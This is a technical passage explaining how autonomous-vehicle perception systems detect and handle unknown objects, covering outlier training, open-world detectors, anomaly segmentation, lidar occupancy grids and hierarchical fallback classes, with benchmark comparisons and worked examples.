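The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The car with three classes would learn to assign each class 0.33 for deer and wheelie bins, so its maximum softmax probability would be low for them. Other methods, such as VOS, generate artificial outliers near the edges of the known clusters.

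VOS seems to help. In the driving test by Lee and colleagues, it had an FPR95 of 46% with COCO unknowns, compared with 60% for the energy score on an ordinary detector. But they also cite an analysis in which most of VOS's advantage disappeared when the known and unknown objects both came from COCO, so some of the gain may come from the change of photo collection.

Outlier training assumes that future unknowns will resemble the training outliers in the features that matter. Pictures of deer might teach a network to reject kangaroos, but they are unlikely to help with a mobility scooter. Choosing outliers that are too similar to the listed classes is also risky. If some of them are actually pedestrians in unusual clothes, the network learns to assign lower confidence to pedestrians.

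A related experiment by Rozumnyi and colleagues shows how much the choice of outliers can matter. They used models such as CLIP that compare pictures with words, and gave each model the 1,000 class names plus a second list of names for things outside them. The score is the share of the picture's total similarity that goes to the class names, so a picture that matches the second list better gets a low score. Only the second list changed between tests:

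| Names on the second list | FPR95, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| Dictionary words far from every class | 75% |
| Close relatives of each class, written by a language model | 59% |
| The correct names of the unknown objects | 14% |

So the models could separate most of these pictures when given the right words. A developer can't supply those words without knowing in advance which unknown objects the robot will meet. This experiment did not retrain any models, but outliers used in training are likely to have the same weakness. Li and colleagues also argue that outlier exposure does not remove the basic confusion between uncertain and unknown objects.

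### What known objects alone can teach

Without outliers in its training data, the network has to learn to reject unknown objects only from examples of known ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible. They call the task learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest its type of model allows as the number of training examples grows. The algorithm must do this for every mixture of known and unknown objects under consideration, however common the unknown ones are.

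A robot cannot reliably tell that an object is not on its list if listed and unlisted objects can look the same to its sensors. Suppose its lidar returns an upright outline that could be a pedestrian, which is on the list, or a kangaroo, which is not. The answer with the fewest errors is "pedestrian" in a city, but "unknown" on an outback road where kangaroos greatly outnumber people. The training data contains only listed objects, so it can be identical in both places. The algorithm then produces the same classifier for both, and that classifier gives the wrong answer in one of them.

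Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable case must meet. If *α* is the weight given to unknown objects, then

min [(1 − *α*)*R*ᵢₙ + *αR*ₒᵤₜ] = (1 − *α*) min *R*ᵢₙ + *α* min *R*ₒᵤₜ

where *R*ᵢₙ is the error on known objects, *R*ₒᵤₜ is the error on unknown ones, and each minimum is the lowest value that any available classifier can reach. Suppose one classifier makes no mistakes on known objects, and another makes none on unknown objects because it rejects everything. The right side is then zero. If known and unknown objects overlap, no single classifier can do both, so the left side is greater than zero and the condition fails.

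Fang and colleagues prove that the task can remain unlearnable even without the overlap, when the available classifiers have limited complexity but can accept infinitely many different inputs. A finite set of training examples leaves gaps, and an unknown object may lie in any of them.

Their positive results cover easier cases, including those where known and unknown images differ clearly in both content and style. They conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere, which fits the uneven results for the Mahalanobis distance.

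Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found these results too pessimistic. The earlier definition requires a single rate of improvement across all the cases considered. If the amount of data needed can vary from case to case, several of the negative results become positive. This is a weaker guarantee for a developer, who doesn't know which case applies and so can't tell how much data is enough. More pictures of listed objects, such as pedestrians, also wouldn't show how common unlisted ones, such as kangaroos, are along the road.

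### Do more accurate classifiers reject better?

Vaze and colleagues found that classifiers that are better at telling listed classes apart are usually better at rejecting unlisted ones. They trained networks on some of the classes in several small image collections and held back the rest as unknowns. Accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC on the unknown ones at 0.95. For several larger networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 when the unknown classes were close in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 when they were more distant.

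Improving ordinary training, for example by running it longer and varying the images more, raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability on the TinyImageNet dataset from 57.7% to 82.7%. That is slightly above the published results of more elaborate methods. Switching to the maximum logit added only 0.3 points. Much of the apparent progress in rejecting unlisted objects may therefore have come from better general training.

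Their explanation is that a more accurate network tends to have better-calibrated confidence, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. This makes low confidence a more useful warning. The argument is incomplete because good calibration on known classes doesn't guarantee low confidence on an object from another class.

Later studies found similar results. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) reports correlations between 0.84 and 0.99 for models that recognise actions in video. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared frozen networks and found AUROCs of 84% to 88% for CLIP, but only 48% to 65% for ResNet-50. But CLIP's training pictures may have included many of the supposedly unknown objects. Vaze and colleagues raise the same concern about one of their own models, which had trained on some of the "unseen" categories before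 its final training.

Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, report what looks like the opposite. They studied unknown objects that the classifier labels with at least 0.9 confidence, and measured the share that the rejection step still accepts. In their first comparison, on 50 known and 50 unknown aircraft variants, they replaced ResNet-50 with DINOv2, a stronger encoder (the part of a network that turns an image into features).

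| Encoder and score | Known aircraft named correctly and accepted | High-confidence unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, maximum softmax | 10% | 48% |
| DINOv2, maximum softmax | 50% | 87% |
| ResNet-50, energy | 20% | 93% |
| DINOv2, energy | 67% | 98% |

The stronger encoder recognised many more of the known aircraft, but the rejection step also accepted a larger share of the high-confidence unknowns as known. An unfamiliar variant can resemble a C-47, for example, so closely that better features make the match look more convincing.

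This is compatible with the finding of Vaze and colleagues, who used AUROC, which covers all unknown objects and every possible threshold. Chen and colleagues looked only at high-confidence unknowns at default thresholds. Suppose a weak classifier gives high confidence to 40 of 100 unknown aircraft and accepts 20 of those 40, a rate of 50%. A stronger one might give high confidence to only 15 and accept 12 of them, so it accepts fewer aircraft but at a higher rate, 80%. The encoder comparison reports only rates, so it doesn't show whether the number of dangerous mistakes went up.

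The comparison is also narrow, covering one dataset and two encoders. The ResNet-50 classifier correctly named and accepted so few known aircraft that its lower rate of false acceptance may partly come from rejecting nearly everything. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that the best FPR95 on their near unknowns fell from 80% with ResNet-50 to 64% with DINOv3, a much larger and more accurate model. Stronger encoders probably reduce mistakes overall, but they still accept many near unknowns, and a high confidence score does not rule out this mistake.

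Chen and colleagues propose a method, EGUR-A, that checks whether an object is similar enough to the class the classifier chose. For an object labelled "pedestrian", it checks whether the features are close to those of training pedestrians, and closer to them than to examples of any other class. It also checks whether most of the nearest training examples are pedestrians, and whether the average pedestrian is clearly nearer than the average of the next closest class. EGUR-A uses the weakest of these results, so a good result on one check can't make up for failure on another. It combines this with a measure of how far the features fall outside the patterns in the known data as a whole.

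The team compared methods at thresholds that reject the same share of known objects. On aircraft, EGUR-A accepted 7% of high-confidence unknowns, compared with 33% for maximum softmax and 10% for ViM, an existing method that combines logits with features. On birds, the figures were 20%, 26% and 25%. But to get these results, EGUR-A rejected 41% of the known birds and 70% of the known aircraft. A robot with similar settings would report many, perhaps most, ordinary pedestrians as "unknown". Chen and colleagues note that even then, the method cannot separate an unknown object from a known class if their features completely overlap.

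## Can it find an object that it has no class for?

Software can calculate a rejection score only for a box that the detector has kept. Scoring all of the roughly 1,000 candidate boxes before the detector discards most of them would not fix this if the score measures resemblance to the listed classes. Most of those boxes cover road, sky or half a tree, which don't resemble a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Their scores would be low, like the kangaroo's, so the software couldn't use the score to pick the kangaroo out.

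*Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) measured this overlap in a detector trained on COCO's 80 classes. It used the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one group's scores would have to shift, on average, to match another's. The distance between confidence scores was 0.405 for known and unknown objects, but only 0.126 for unknown objects and background. To find the kangaroo, the software needs an objectness score that is high for any object, listed or not, and low for background.

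### Training a detector to find objects in general

ORE, which Joseph and colleagues built in 2021, was an early attempt to learn about unknown objects without extra labelling. It builds on Faster R-CNN, whose first stage gives each proposed region an objectness score. During training, ORE takes the highest-scoring proposals that overlap no labelled object and labels them "unknown". These machine-made labels are known as pseudo-labels. If a street scene contains an unlabelled wheelie bin with a high objectness score, the network learns to classify it as "unknown" instead of ignoring it.

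ORE cut the number of unknown objects labelled as known classes from 13,396 to 8,234, while its mean average precision on the known classes stayed at about 56. But this count also falls when a detector returns no box for unknown objects. Later studies therefore measure unknown recall, the percentage of labelled unknown objects for which the detector returns an "unknown" box in the right place.

*OW-DAR* (Ye, Xi and Luo, 2026) compares detectors on a benchmark that introduces COCO's 80 classes in four stages. The table gives some results from the first stage, when the detectors know the fewest classes. The ORE figure is for a version without one component, which was originally fitted with the help of labelled unknown objects.

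| Detector | Main idea for finding unknown objects | Unknown recall | Known-class precision (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE (2021) | Pseudo-label background proposals with high objectness | 1.5% | 71.4 |
| OW-DETR (2022) | Pseudo-label regions where the network's attention is strong | 5.7% | 73.1 |
| PROB (2023) | Model what the features of labelled objects have in common | 17.6% | 73.5 |
| ORTH (2024) | Separate "is it an object?" from "which class?" in the features | 24.6% | 71.6 |
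| OW-DAR (2026) | Look for regions that are hard to reconstruct | 52.1% | 75.1 |

Recall of unknown objects has risen a great deal in five years without a loss on the known classes. Ye and colleagues attribute the low early figures to networks that learned to score objectness only from labelled objects. Such a network tends to treat an unlabelled object as background if it looks very different from the labelled ones.

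Their own method tries to avoid this dependence with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. The software blanks out random parts of the image features and has the autoencoder fill them in. Road and sky are repetitive, so the errors there are small. Objects have more varied structure and usually produce larger errors. The software averages the error over candidate regions, which come from an older algorithm that groups pixels without using classes. It then compares the error with two fitted curves, one for objects and one for background:

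label = (*f* / (*f* + *b*))^*γ*

Here *f* and *b* are the heights of the object and background curves at that error, and *γ* controls how strongly the method discounts doubtful regions. If *f* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.2, the label is 0.75 with *γ* = 1 and 0.56 with *γ* = 2.

Reconstruction error is only an indirect measure of objectness. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that background with repetitive texture or partial occlusion can also produce large errors. A smooth grey crate on loose gravel would probably be hard to detect this way. Unknown recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a detector could score well by covering the image with boxes.

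Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024), in *UNCOVER*, changed what the network learns to predict. Many detectors learn objectness from how well a box fits a labelled object, and a network can rarely draw a tight box around something it has never seen. UNCOVER, which came from Bosch and Kiel University, predicts occupancy instead:

occupancy = area of the box that lies on any labelled object / area of the box

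Suppose a box with an area of 100 lies entirely inside a caravan with an area of 400. The usual overlap measure, intersection over union, is 100/400, or 0.25, because the box misses most of the caravan. Its occupancy is 1 because the caravan fills the whole box. A box that straddles two parked cars, with 40% of its area on each, has an occupancy of 0.8 but fits neither car well. Both boxes contain plenty of evidence of an object, and occupancy rewards the network for detecting it.

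UNCOVER also adds an "unknown" class and trains it with everyday photographs. It builds each training image from two street scenes and two everyday photographs, then blends in another street scene so that the everyday objects look less out of place. On the road, UNCOVER keeps a box with a low class score as "unknown" if the box's predicted occupancy is at least 0.01.

The team compared occupancy with the built-in objectness score of YOLOX, the detector they modified, using the same extra training images for both. On road scenes with lost cargo, occupancy raised recall on unknown objects from 49% to 59%. It made no real difference on BDD100K, where the "unknown" objects were traffic signs and lights (39% either way). On Cityscapes, a collection of European street scenes, unknown recall rose from 13% to 16%, and precision on the known classes rose slightly.

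The Cityscapes result matters most for a robot in a town. The unknown objects there included wheelie bins, pushchairs, bags, wheelchairs, animals and trailers, many small or partly hidden. The detector missed five out of six unknown objects, even though the test counted its 100 best "unknown" boxes in each image, far more than a planner could reasonably brake for.

Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining the detector. Their method, NAN-SPOT, takes the feature vector that an existing detector has already computed for each candidate box and calculates its negative-aware norm:

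NAN = (|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + … + |*z*_d|) / number of entries above zero

The vectors (6, 0, 0, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both add up to 8, but the first has two active entries and a norm of 4, while the second has four active entries and a norm of 2. A high norm therefore means a strong response concentrated in few entries. Known and unknown objects both often have a high norm, but so do tiny fragments and boxes along the edge of the image. NAN-SPOT therefore combines the norm with the detector's confidence, the size of the box and its distance from the image edge. A random forest, which averages the answers of 100 small decision trees, turns these numbers into an objectness score.

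On a test set with 1,853 labelled unknown objects, NAN-SPOT detected 39.2% of them as unknown, compared with 37.6% for PROB. It mislabelled 308 unknown objects as known classes, against 1,855 for PROB, and its precision on the known classes was slightly higher. Training the forest took about a minute, while training PROB took 140 hours on a graphics processor.

The norm accounts for little of this, since recall was still 37.4% without it. The comparison also isn't quite equal, because the forest learned from about 400 images in which people had labelled the unknown objects, whereas PROB learned objectness only from labelled known objects. A developer may conclude that a few hundred carefully labelled images help more than a more sophisticated score. The recall figure averages over increasingly strict requirements for how tightly a box must fit, so the remaining 61% is not all missed objects.

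A detector with no kangaroo class may find a kangaroo but draw two overlapping boxes around it, one labelled "unknown" and the other "pedestrian". *Beyond Proposals* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that chooses between the known and "unknown" labels for each group of overlapping boxes. It links boxes whose intersection over union is at least 0.6, cuts out the area that the linked boxes cover, and passes it to DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder. A small classifier then produces logits for the known classes. If the log-sum-exp of these logits is below a threshold, the software deletes the known labels in the group. Otherwise it deletes the "unknown" labels.

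The method raised average precision on unknown birds from 27.0 to 40.5 and on unknown vehicles from 14.4 to 19.8 compared with the detector it extends, with no loss on known ones. Roughly half of the gain on birds came from a training change that gives more weight to badly placed boxes. The grouping step filters existing boxes and adds no new ones.

In those tests, "unknown" means only a new kind of bird among birds or a new kind of vehicle among vehicles. Tang and colleagues adopt this limit because the wider task is poorly defined. Nobody can say how many objects a street contains if every wheel, poster and pile of leaves might count. A driving robot can use a more natural limit and look for anything on the road that isn't road.

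### Finding what does not belong on the road

Anomaly segmentation scores every pixel by how badly it fits the known classes. The software marks the pixels that score above a threshold and groups adjacent ones into components. Each component is a possible obstacle with a position and an outline but no class label.

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, reviewed the main methods. One of the strongest is RbA, short for "rejected by all". It uses a segmentation network that proposes soft masks, each with its own class probabilities. For each pixel and class, the software multiplies every mask's strength at that pixel by the mask's probability for the class, and adds up the products. With *q*ₖ as the total for class *k*, the score is

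RbA = −(tanh *q*₁ + tanh *q*₂ + … + tanh *q*_K)

Suppose a pixel of ordinary tarmac has a total of 0.98 for road and almost nothing for any other class, which gives it a score of about −0.75. A pixel on a fallen crate might have 0.1 for road and 0.05 for car, which gives −0.15. A threshold of −0.4 then flags the crate but not the tarmac. Unlike softmax probabilities, the totals don't have to add up to 1, so a pixel can belong to no class.

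Researchers mostly test such methods on three collections. Lost and Found shows small obstacles on German roads. The filtered version that Shoeb and colleagues use has 1,043 test images with 1,709 objects from seven categories. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has fewer objects, 388 in 327 images, but they are of 31 kinds, and some of the scenes are dark or snowy. The benchmark also has an anomaly track of 100 images, where the strange object can be anywhere, including on the pavement or in the sky. Fishyscapes reuses Lost and Found images and adds street scenes with objects pasted in from other datasets. Shoeb and colleagues leave the pasted scenes out of their comparison. Many methods also train on pasted objects, so a model could do well by recognising the pasting.

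One of the two kinds of score in use, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), counts pixels. It combines the share of flagged pixels that lie on unknown objects with the share of unknown-object pixels that the software flags, over all thresholds. It can be high even when the software misses an obstacle. If the unknown objects in a scene are a sofa of 9,900 pixels and a brick of 100, a method that finds only the sofa finds 99% of the pixels but only half of the objects.

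The F1 score counts components instead:

F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + false alarms + missed)

A method that finds eight obstacles, misses two and reports four that don't exist scores 16/22, or 73%. The benchmarks average this score over several standards for how closely the outline must match the obstacle.

The table gives AUPRC and then F1, both in per cent. The first five rows come from Shoeb and colleagues. The last row is a method from *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026).

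| Method | Trained with outlier images | Obstacle track | Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | no | 16 / 6 | 30 / 10 |
| JSRNet | no | 28 / 11 | 74 / 36 |
| PixOOD | no | 89 / 51 | 85 / 44 |
| RbA | yes | 95 / 57 | 79 / 59 |
| LR | yes | 92 / 78 | 84 / 73 |
| SAM 2 with depth | no | 51 / 43 | 72 / 50 |

In the obstacle track, RbA has the best pixel score, but LR has the best score on whole obstacles, 21 points ahead of RbA. LR works with complete segments, which it gets from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that outlines the region indicated by a prompt.

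To catch 95% of the obstacle pixels in Lost and Found, LR had to flag 100% of the normal pixels as well, a weakness that neither column shows. The likely reason is that SAM gives no mask to an object that no prompt points to, so only a threshold that flags everything will include that object.

JSRNet learns what road normally looks like and flags whatever it can't reproduce. It worked fairly well on Lost and Found, whose images resemble the Cityscapes training data in lighting, camera and place, but poorly on the obstacle track, which includes night and snow scenes. A method trained on a limited set of roads can mistake unfamiliar weather for an obstacle.

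Training with outliers helps a network find unknown objects but somewhat lowers its accuracy on the known classes. Shoeb and colleagues tested this with one network, using a standard uncertainty score. Outlier training nearly doubled its AUPRC on the obstacle track, from 43% to 82%, but lowered its accuracy on the Cityscapes classes by about 2 points, from 83%. For RbA, the loss was 2.5 points. A car encounters pedestrians far more often than lost cargo, so some developers would not accept that loss. A separate module for unknown objects avoids it because the original network is left unchanged.

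Speed is another obstacle to using these methods in a car. Several of the leading ones rely on an image encoder with about 200 million parameters. Schmarje and colleagues ran two older segmentation methods at about 3 images a second, compared with 26 for UNCOVER. The slower one found fewer lost objects than UNCOVER, but the other found more (70% against 50%). UNCOVER found all the larger objects from the anomaly track, while the segmentation methods found fewer than 20%, perhaps because their masks broke into pieces. However, that test may have contained only 16 objects, since its published percentages are all multiples of 6.25.

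Varghese and colleagues, two of whom work at Volkswagen's software company CARIAD, tried to do without any special training. They use SAM 2, a later version of SAM, to outline the road. Three prompt points near the bottom of the image mark what should be road, two near the top mark what should not, and a rectangle limits the search to the lower 70%. SAM 2 returns a logit *ℓ* for each pixel, and the software turns it round:

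score = 1 − 1/(1 + *e*^−*ℓ*)

A pixel that SAM 2 confidently assigns to the road has a large positive logit and a score near 0, while a pixel on a crate in the middle of the lane scores near 1. The software marks every pixel that scores above 0.5. It then widens the road outline by 10 pixels to allow for ragged edges and joins the marked pixels inside the widened outline into components. It deletes components smaller than 200 pixels as noise, and larger ones that touch the bottom of the image because they are usually the car's bonnet.

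Manhole covers, painted markings and shadows remain. To remove them, the software uses a second pretrained model to estimate depth from the single image, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares the median depth inside each component with that of a ring of road around it, and drops the component if the difference is below 0.001. For example, a crate with a median of 0.62 in a ring at 0.58 would stay, because the difference is 0.04. The software would drop a manhole cover at 0.5803 in a ring at 0.5800, a difference of 0.0003.

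The depth check raised F1 from 23% to 34% on a set of 20 road videos, but by less than one point on Lost and Found. On the obstacle track, the method clearly beats the seven simpler approaches that Varghese and colleagues compared it with, the best of which reached an AUPRC of 31%. But it is far behind both PixOOD, which also uses no outlier images, and the best methods that do use them. Its AUPRC on the anomaly track was only 15%, the lowest of the eight methods compared, partly because it is designed to look only at the road.

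The prompts are a weakness. When SAM 2 was given a single point instead of the full set, AUPRC on the videos fell from 93% to 7%. Varghese and colleagues also warn that a nearby obstacle can lie under one of the points meant to mark road. The software would then prompt SAM 2 with a point that marks the crate as road, just when the crate is closest. The method needs no list of objects, but it still depends on one known class, the road.

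### Finding obstacles by shape and motion

Lidar detects a fallen crate even if the robot's software has no class for crates, because the crate reflects the lidar's beams. Autoware, for example, removes the lidar points that belong to the ground and treats the rest as obstacles. Software can also group points that are close together to separate one obstacle from the next.

A single scan is noisy, so robots often combine scans in an occupancy grid. The grid divides the surroundings into cells and stores the probability that something fills each one. The usual update uses log-odds:

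*L*_new = *L*_old + log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the probability of occupancy based on the latest measurement alone. A cell starts at *L* = 0, which means 50%. If each lidar return from the cell gives *p* = 0.7, it adds 0.85 to *L*, and after three returns the probability is 93%. A beam that passes through the cell might give *p* = 0.4, which subtracts 0.41. After the kangaroo has left, it takes seven such beams to bring the cell below 50%. Settings that make the grid more resistant to noise also make it slower to clear cells that are no longer occupied.

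An occupancy network predicts which cells in a 3D grid are filled, often from camera images alone. It doesn't need a name for the object, but it has to learn from examples which image patterns indicate solid matter, so unusual shapes or materials can mislead it much as they mislead a detector.

A robot can also use motion to find an object that it has no class for. A fixed roadside camera can subtract the background, but a moving robot has to correct for its own movement, then look for cells that were empty and are now full. This can reveal a kangaroo crossing the road, but not one sitting still or a crate that fell before the robot arrived.

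A robot can also use geometry to check a camera-based detector's output. Schmarje and colleagues added a depth filter to UNCOVER that distinguishes upright objects from the road. The road gets steadily farther away from the bottom of the image to the top, so its depth changes from one row of pixels to the next, while the front of a crate is at nearly the same distance all the way up. The filter measures the vertical change in depth inside each bounding box and keeps the box if at least 30% of its pixels show almost no change.

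For the version of UNCOVER trained on Cityscapes, the filter removed about a quarter of the false alarms on the road without changing recall of unknown objects. For the version trained on BDD100K, false alarms on Cityscapes instead rose by 14%, although recall also improved. The filter has little effect on distant boxes, because the depth map shows no usable change there and the software keeps them all. Schmarje and colleagues consider this acceptable because nearby objects matter most for the robot's next action.

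### Does geometry make classes unnecessary?

A robot that can measure solid matter in its path may not need a class list to avoid collisions. The argument is strong for a fallen load, which is large and rises well above the road. The robot should stop or steer round it whatever it contains.

In both depth experiments, a camera-based model proposed obstacles, and depth was used only to reject some of those proposals. The results suggest that depth is useful for checking what a camera-based model proposes, but they don't measure how many obstacles a robot could find from depth alone.

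Thin objects are hard to detect because lidar beams spread apart with distance. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap between them is about 17 centimetres at 50 metres. A post 5 centimetres wide may fall between them or return a single point from each row of beams. Apollo's pipeline deletes clusters with fewer than three points, so it could discard the post even when the lidar has hit it. At 10 metres the gap is only 3.5 centimetres, but a car at motorway speed can't stop within 10 metres.

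Flat objects are hard to detect because they resemble the ground. Software that removes all lidar points within 10 centimetres of the estimated road surface also removes a plank 8 centimetres thick. Lowering the limit would keep the plank, but bumps, kerbs and errors in the ground estimate would appear as obstacles. Tall grass also causes false obstacles because it returns lidar points, even though many robots could drive through it.

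Varghese and colleagues accept that their depth check may fail on flat debris and spills, but argue that these are usually less dangerous than objects that stick out of the road, and that the appearance score already catches some of them. The first argument is reasonable for a sheet of cardboard, but less so for a plank with nails in it or a patch of oil. The second is weaker, because the depth check runs after the appearance score and can remove a flat object that the score has caught. Their very low limit reduces this risk, and the check compares depth in both directions, so it can keep a hole as well as a bump.

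Deciding what to do about an obstacle is harder than finding it. A plastic bag and a rock can have the same size, outline and position. Braking hard for the bag on a motorway may cause a rear-end collision, while driving over the rock may wreck the car. Schmarje and colleagues, some of them at Bosch, warn that false alarms can be as dangerous as missed objects when they trigger emergency braking. Motion and radar measurements may help, since a bag often moves in the wind and reflects little radar, but using them to tell the two apart is already a rough classification.

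A survey by Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk also says that an animal on the road calls for a different response from lost cargo, because the animal may move. They found little research on how a planner should account for an obstacle whose behaviour nobody has described. A robot can detect a crouching kangaroo and a crate as stationary clusters of equal size, even though the kangaroo may jump in front of the car.

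## When can it fall back on a coarse class such as vehicle or human?

If the robot's software could report the crouching kangaroo as "animal", the planner could treat it as something that may move and the crate as something that won't. The planner doesn't need the species for this. Likewise, "vehicle" is often enough for a tractor that the detector can't distinguish from a truck. To give such answers, the software needs a class hierarchy whose root class, "object", covers everything.

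The car with three classes gains little from falling back on a coarser class, because the only class broader than "vehicle" is "object". A developer who wants a useful fallback has to train the network on finer classes than the planner needs.

### Adding probabilities up the tree

Suppose the list has five fine classes. Car, truck and bus belong to "vehicle", and adult and child belong to "human". For a dim shape ahead, the network gives car 0.35, truck 0.30, bus 0.25, adult 0.06 and child 0.04. A flat classifier, which ignores the hierarchy, reports "car", even though its probability is only 0.35. Adding the probabilities within each coarse class gives 0.90 for "vehicle" and 0.10 for "human", which add up to 1 for "object", the class that covers both.

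The simplest rule is to report the most specific class whose probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 the answer is "vehicle", and with 0.95 it is "object".

Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, looked for the best balance between accuracy and specificity. They count an answer as correct if it names the object's fine class or any class above it, so "vehicle" is correct for a truck. A classifier that always answered "object" would be 100% accurate and useless. Each correct answer therefore earns a reward for the information it gives:

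*r*ᵥ = log₂(fine classes on the whole list) − log₂(fine classes under *v*)

The reward is log₂ 5 = 2.32 for car, 2.32 − log₂ 3 = 0.74 for vehicle, 1.32 for human and 0 for object. The rule picks the class with the largest value of

(*r*ᵥ + *λ*) × *p*ᵥ

where *p*ᵥ is the probability of the class and *λ* is an extra reward for being right at any level. As *λ* grows, the answer for the dim shape moves up the tree:

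| *λ* | Car | Vehicle | Object | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 | car |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.56 | 1 | vehicle |
| 10 | 4.31 | 9.66 | 10 | object |

Car and vehicle tie when 0.81 + 0.35*λ* = 0.66 + 0.90*λ*, which gives a *λ* of about 0.27. Vehicle and object tie when 0.66 + 0.90*λ* = *λ*, which gives a *λ* of about 6.6.

The developer chooses an accuracy, such as 95%, and the software searches for the *λ* at which the classifier just reaches it on validation images (labelled images held back from training). Deng and colleagues prove that, under conditions that normally hold in practice, this search finds the classifier with the highest average reward at that accuracy.

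In a test with 57 fine classes, the flat classifier was right 39% of the time. With its target accuracy set to 90%, the hierarchical version named a fine class for 27% of the images and one of five basic categories, such as dog or cat, for 49%. On 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same target, it named a fine class for 28% of the images, "entity" (the root) for 17%, and an intermediate class for the rest. Modern networks are far more accurate than these classifiers, so they would need to fall back on a coarser class less often.

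Under the standard reward, how confident a robot must be to choose a coarse class over "object" depends on how many fine classes the coarse class covers. "Vehicle" scores higher than "object" when its probability exceeds *λ*/(*r*ᵥ + *λ*). With *λ* = 2, that threshold is 73% for vehicle but only 60% for human, because "human" covers fewer fine classes and so has a higher reward. If a developer split vehicles into ten types and kept the two human classes, the thresholds would become 88% and 44%, even though the objects on the road were the same. Deng and colleagues allow any non-negative reward, so a developer could base the rewards on how much each answer helps the planner. But every wrong answer would still get a reward of zero, so calling a child a truck would score the same as calling the child an adult.

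### Why a cow can come out as "human"

The rule works reasonably well for an unlisted object that belongs under a listed coarse class. Deng and colleagues removed three dog breeds, the ambulance and the race car from both the training data and the hierarchy. Their classifier still chose a correct coarse class for these objects much of the time, whereas a flat classifier can only get them wrong. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector that had no "unknown" output on images with unlisted trucks. The detector labelled the trucks "car" in 66% of cases, and moving up one level would have changed those labels to "vehicle", which is correct.

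A cow fits in the example tree only directly under "object", but the network must still divide a total probability of 1 among vehicles and humans. Suppose it gives the cow 0.45 for adult, 0.35 for child, 0.10 for car and 0.05 each for truck and bus. No fine class reaches 0.5, but adding the weak guesses for adult and child gives "human" 0.80, which looks confident. With *λ* = 2, the scores are 1.94 for adult, 2.66 for human and 2 for object, so the software reports "human".

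The root's probability is always 1, so it can't be used to tell whether an object belongs on the tree. The rule outputs "object" when the probability is spread across branches, so it won't output that for a cow that resembles one branch more than the other. The root therefore needs a separate test to reject objects that don't belong, such as a threshold on the maximum logit or on the distance from the training examples.

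The accuracy guarantee doesn't cover the cow either, because it holds only for data like the validation images. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate on listed objects, and one object in ten on a country road is a cow that it calls "human". Its overall accuracy there falls to 0.9 × 95%, or about 86%.

### Giving every branch its own "unknown"

Hierarchical novelty detection, which Kibok Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, adds an output for new kinds of object under every coarse class. The training data has no unknown vehicles, so the method trains the network to label some images of cars "new kind of vehicle", as if car were not on the list. The network can then learn to recognize objects that share features with trucks and buses but are neither. Zhou, Wandelburg and Beyerer applied this training to a detector for driving scenes in *Unknown-Aware Hierarchical Object Detection in the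 Context of Automated Driving* (2023).

According to *Arbor* (2026), hierarchical novelty detection finds new classes but loses accuracy on the known ones. This is plausible because the same car images serve as examples of both "car" and "not any listed vehicle".

*Arbor* addresses a problem with combining datasets labeled at different levels of detail. In its example, some images have precise labels such as "container ship", and others have only "cargo ship". The second group includes bulk carriers, which have no precise label. Standard training assumes that every type of cargo ship is equally likely to have received the coarse label. Bulk carriers always receive it, so the assumption fails and the classifier labels them as container ships. *Arbor* adds a class under "cargo ship" for all the types without a precise label. A robot developer could face the same problem with old road data in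 which annotators marked tractors only as "vehicle".

Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a separate small classifier for each coarse class. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) explain the method in *ProHOC*. In the example tree, the vehicle classifier would learn to name cars, trucks and buses, and to give all three the same probability for anything else, such as a person. The software starts at the root and moves down while its confidence at each step exceeds a threshold. It might classify a tractor as a vehicle, then stop at that class because car, truck and bus get similar probabilities.

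The root classifier gets only half of this training, because every labelled object belongs somewhere under the root and there are no examples of anything else. It can therefore still label a cow as human with high confidence, although the system may stop at that class instead of going on to label the cow an adult. Wallin and colleagues also point out that developers have to set the thresholds using known objects, and it isn't clear how to choose values that suit unknown ones.

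### How ProHOC combines the levels

ProHOC doesn't use these thresholds. It trains one network for each level of the tree, so the example would need one network to separate vehicles from humans and another to separate the five fine classes. Wallin and colleagues expect the coarse network to rely on features that all vehicles share, and the fine network on details that distinguish a truck from a bus. The coarse network should then classify an unfamiliar vehicle with high confidence, and the fine network with low confidence.

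For each coarse class, the software calculates a score for "none of the listed types":

*s* = *H* + 1 − (total probability of the listed types)

*H* is the entropy of the listed types, which is high when their probabilities are nearly equal. For the dim shape, the probabilities of car, truck and bus total 0.90 and their entropy is 1.09, so *s* is 1.19. The software then divides *s* and the three probabilities by their sum, 2.09. If the object is a vehicle, it has a 0.57 probability of being an unlisted type and a 0.17 probability of being a car.

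It does the same at the root. If the coarse network gives 0.90 for vehicle and 0.10 for human, the results are 0.68 for vehicle, 0.25 for an unknown object and the rest for human.

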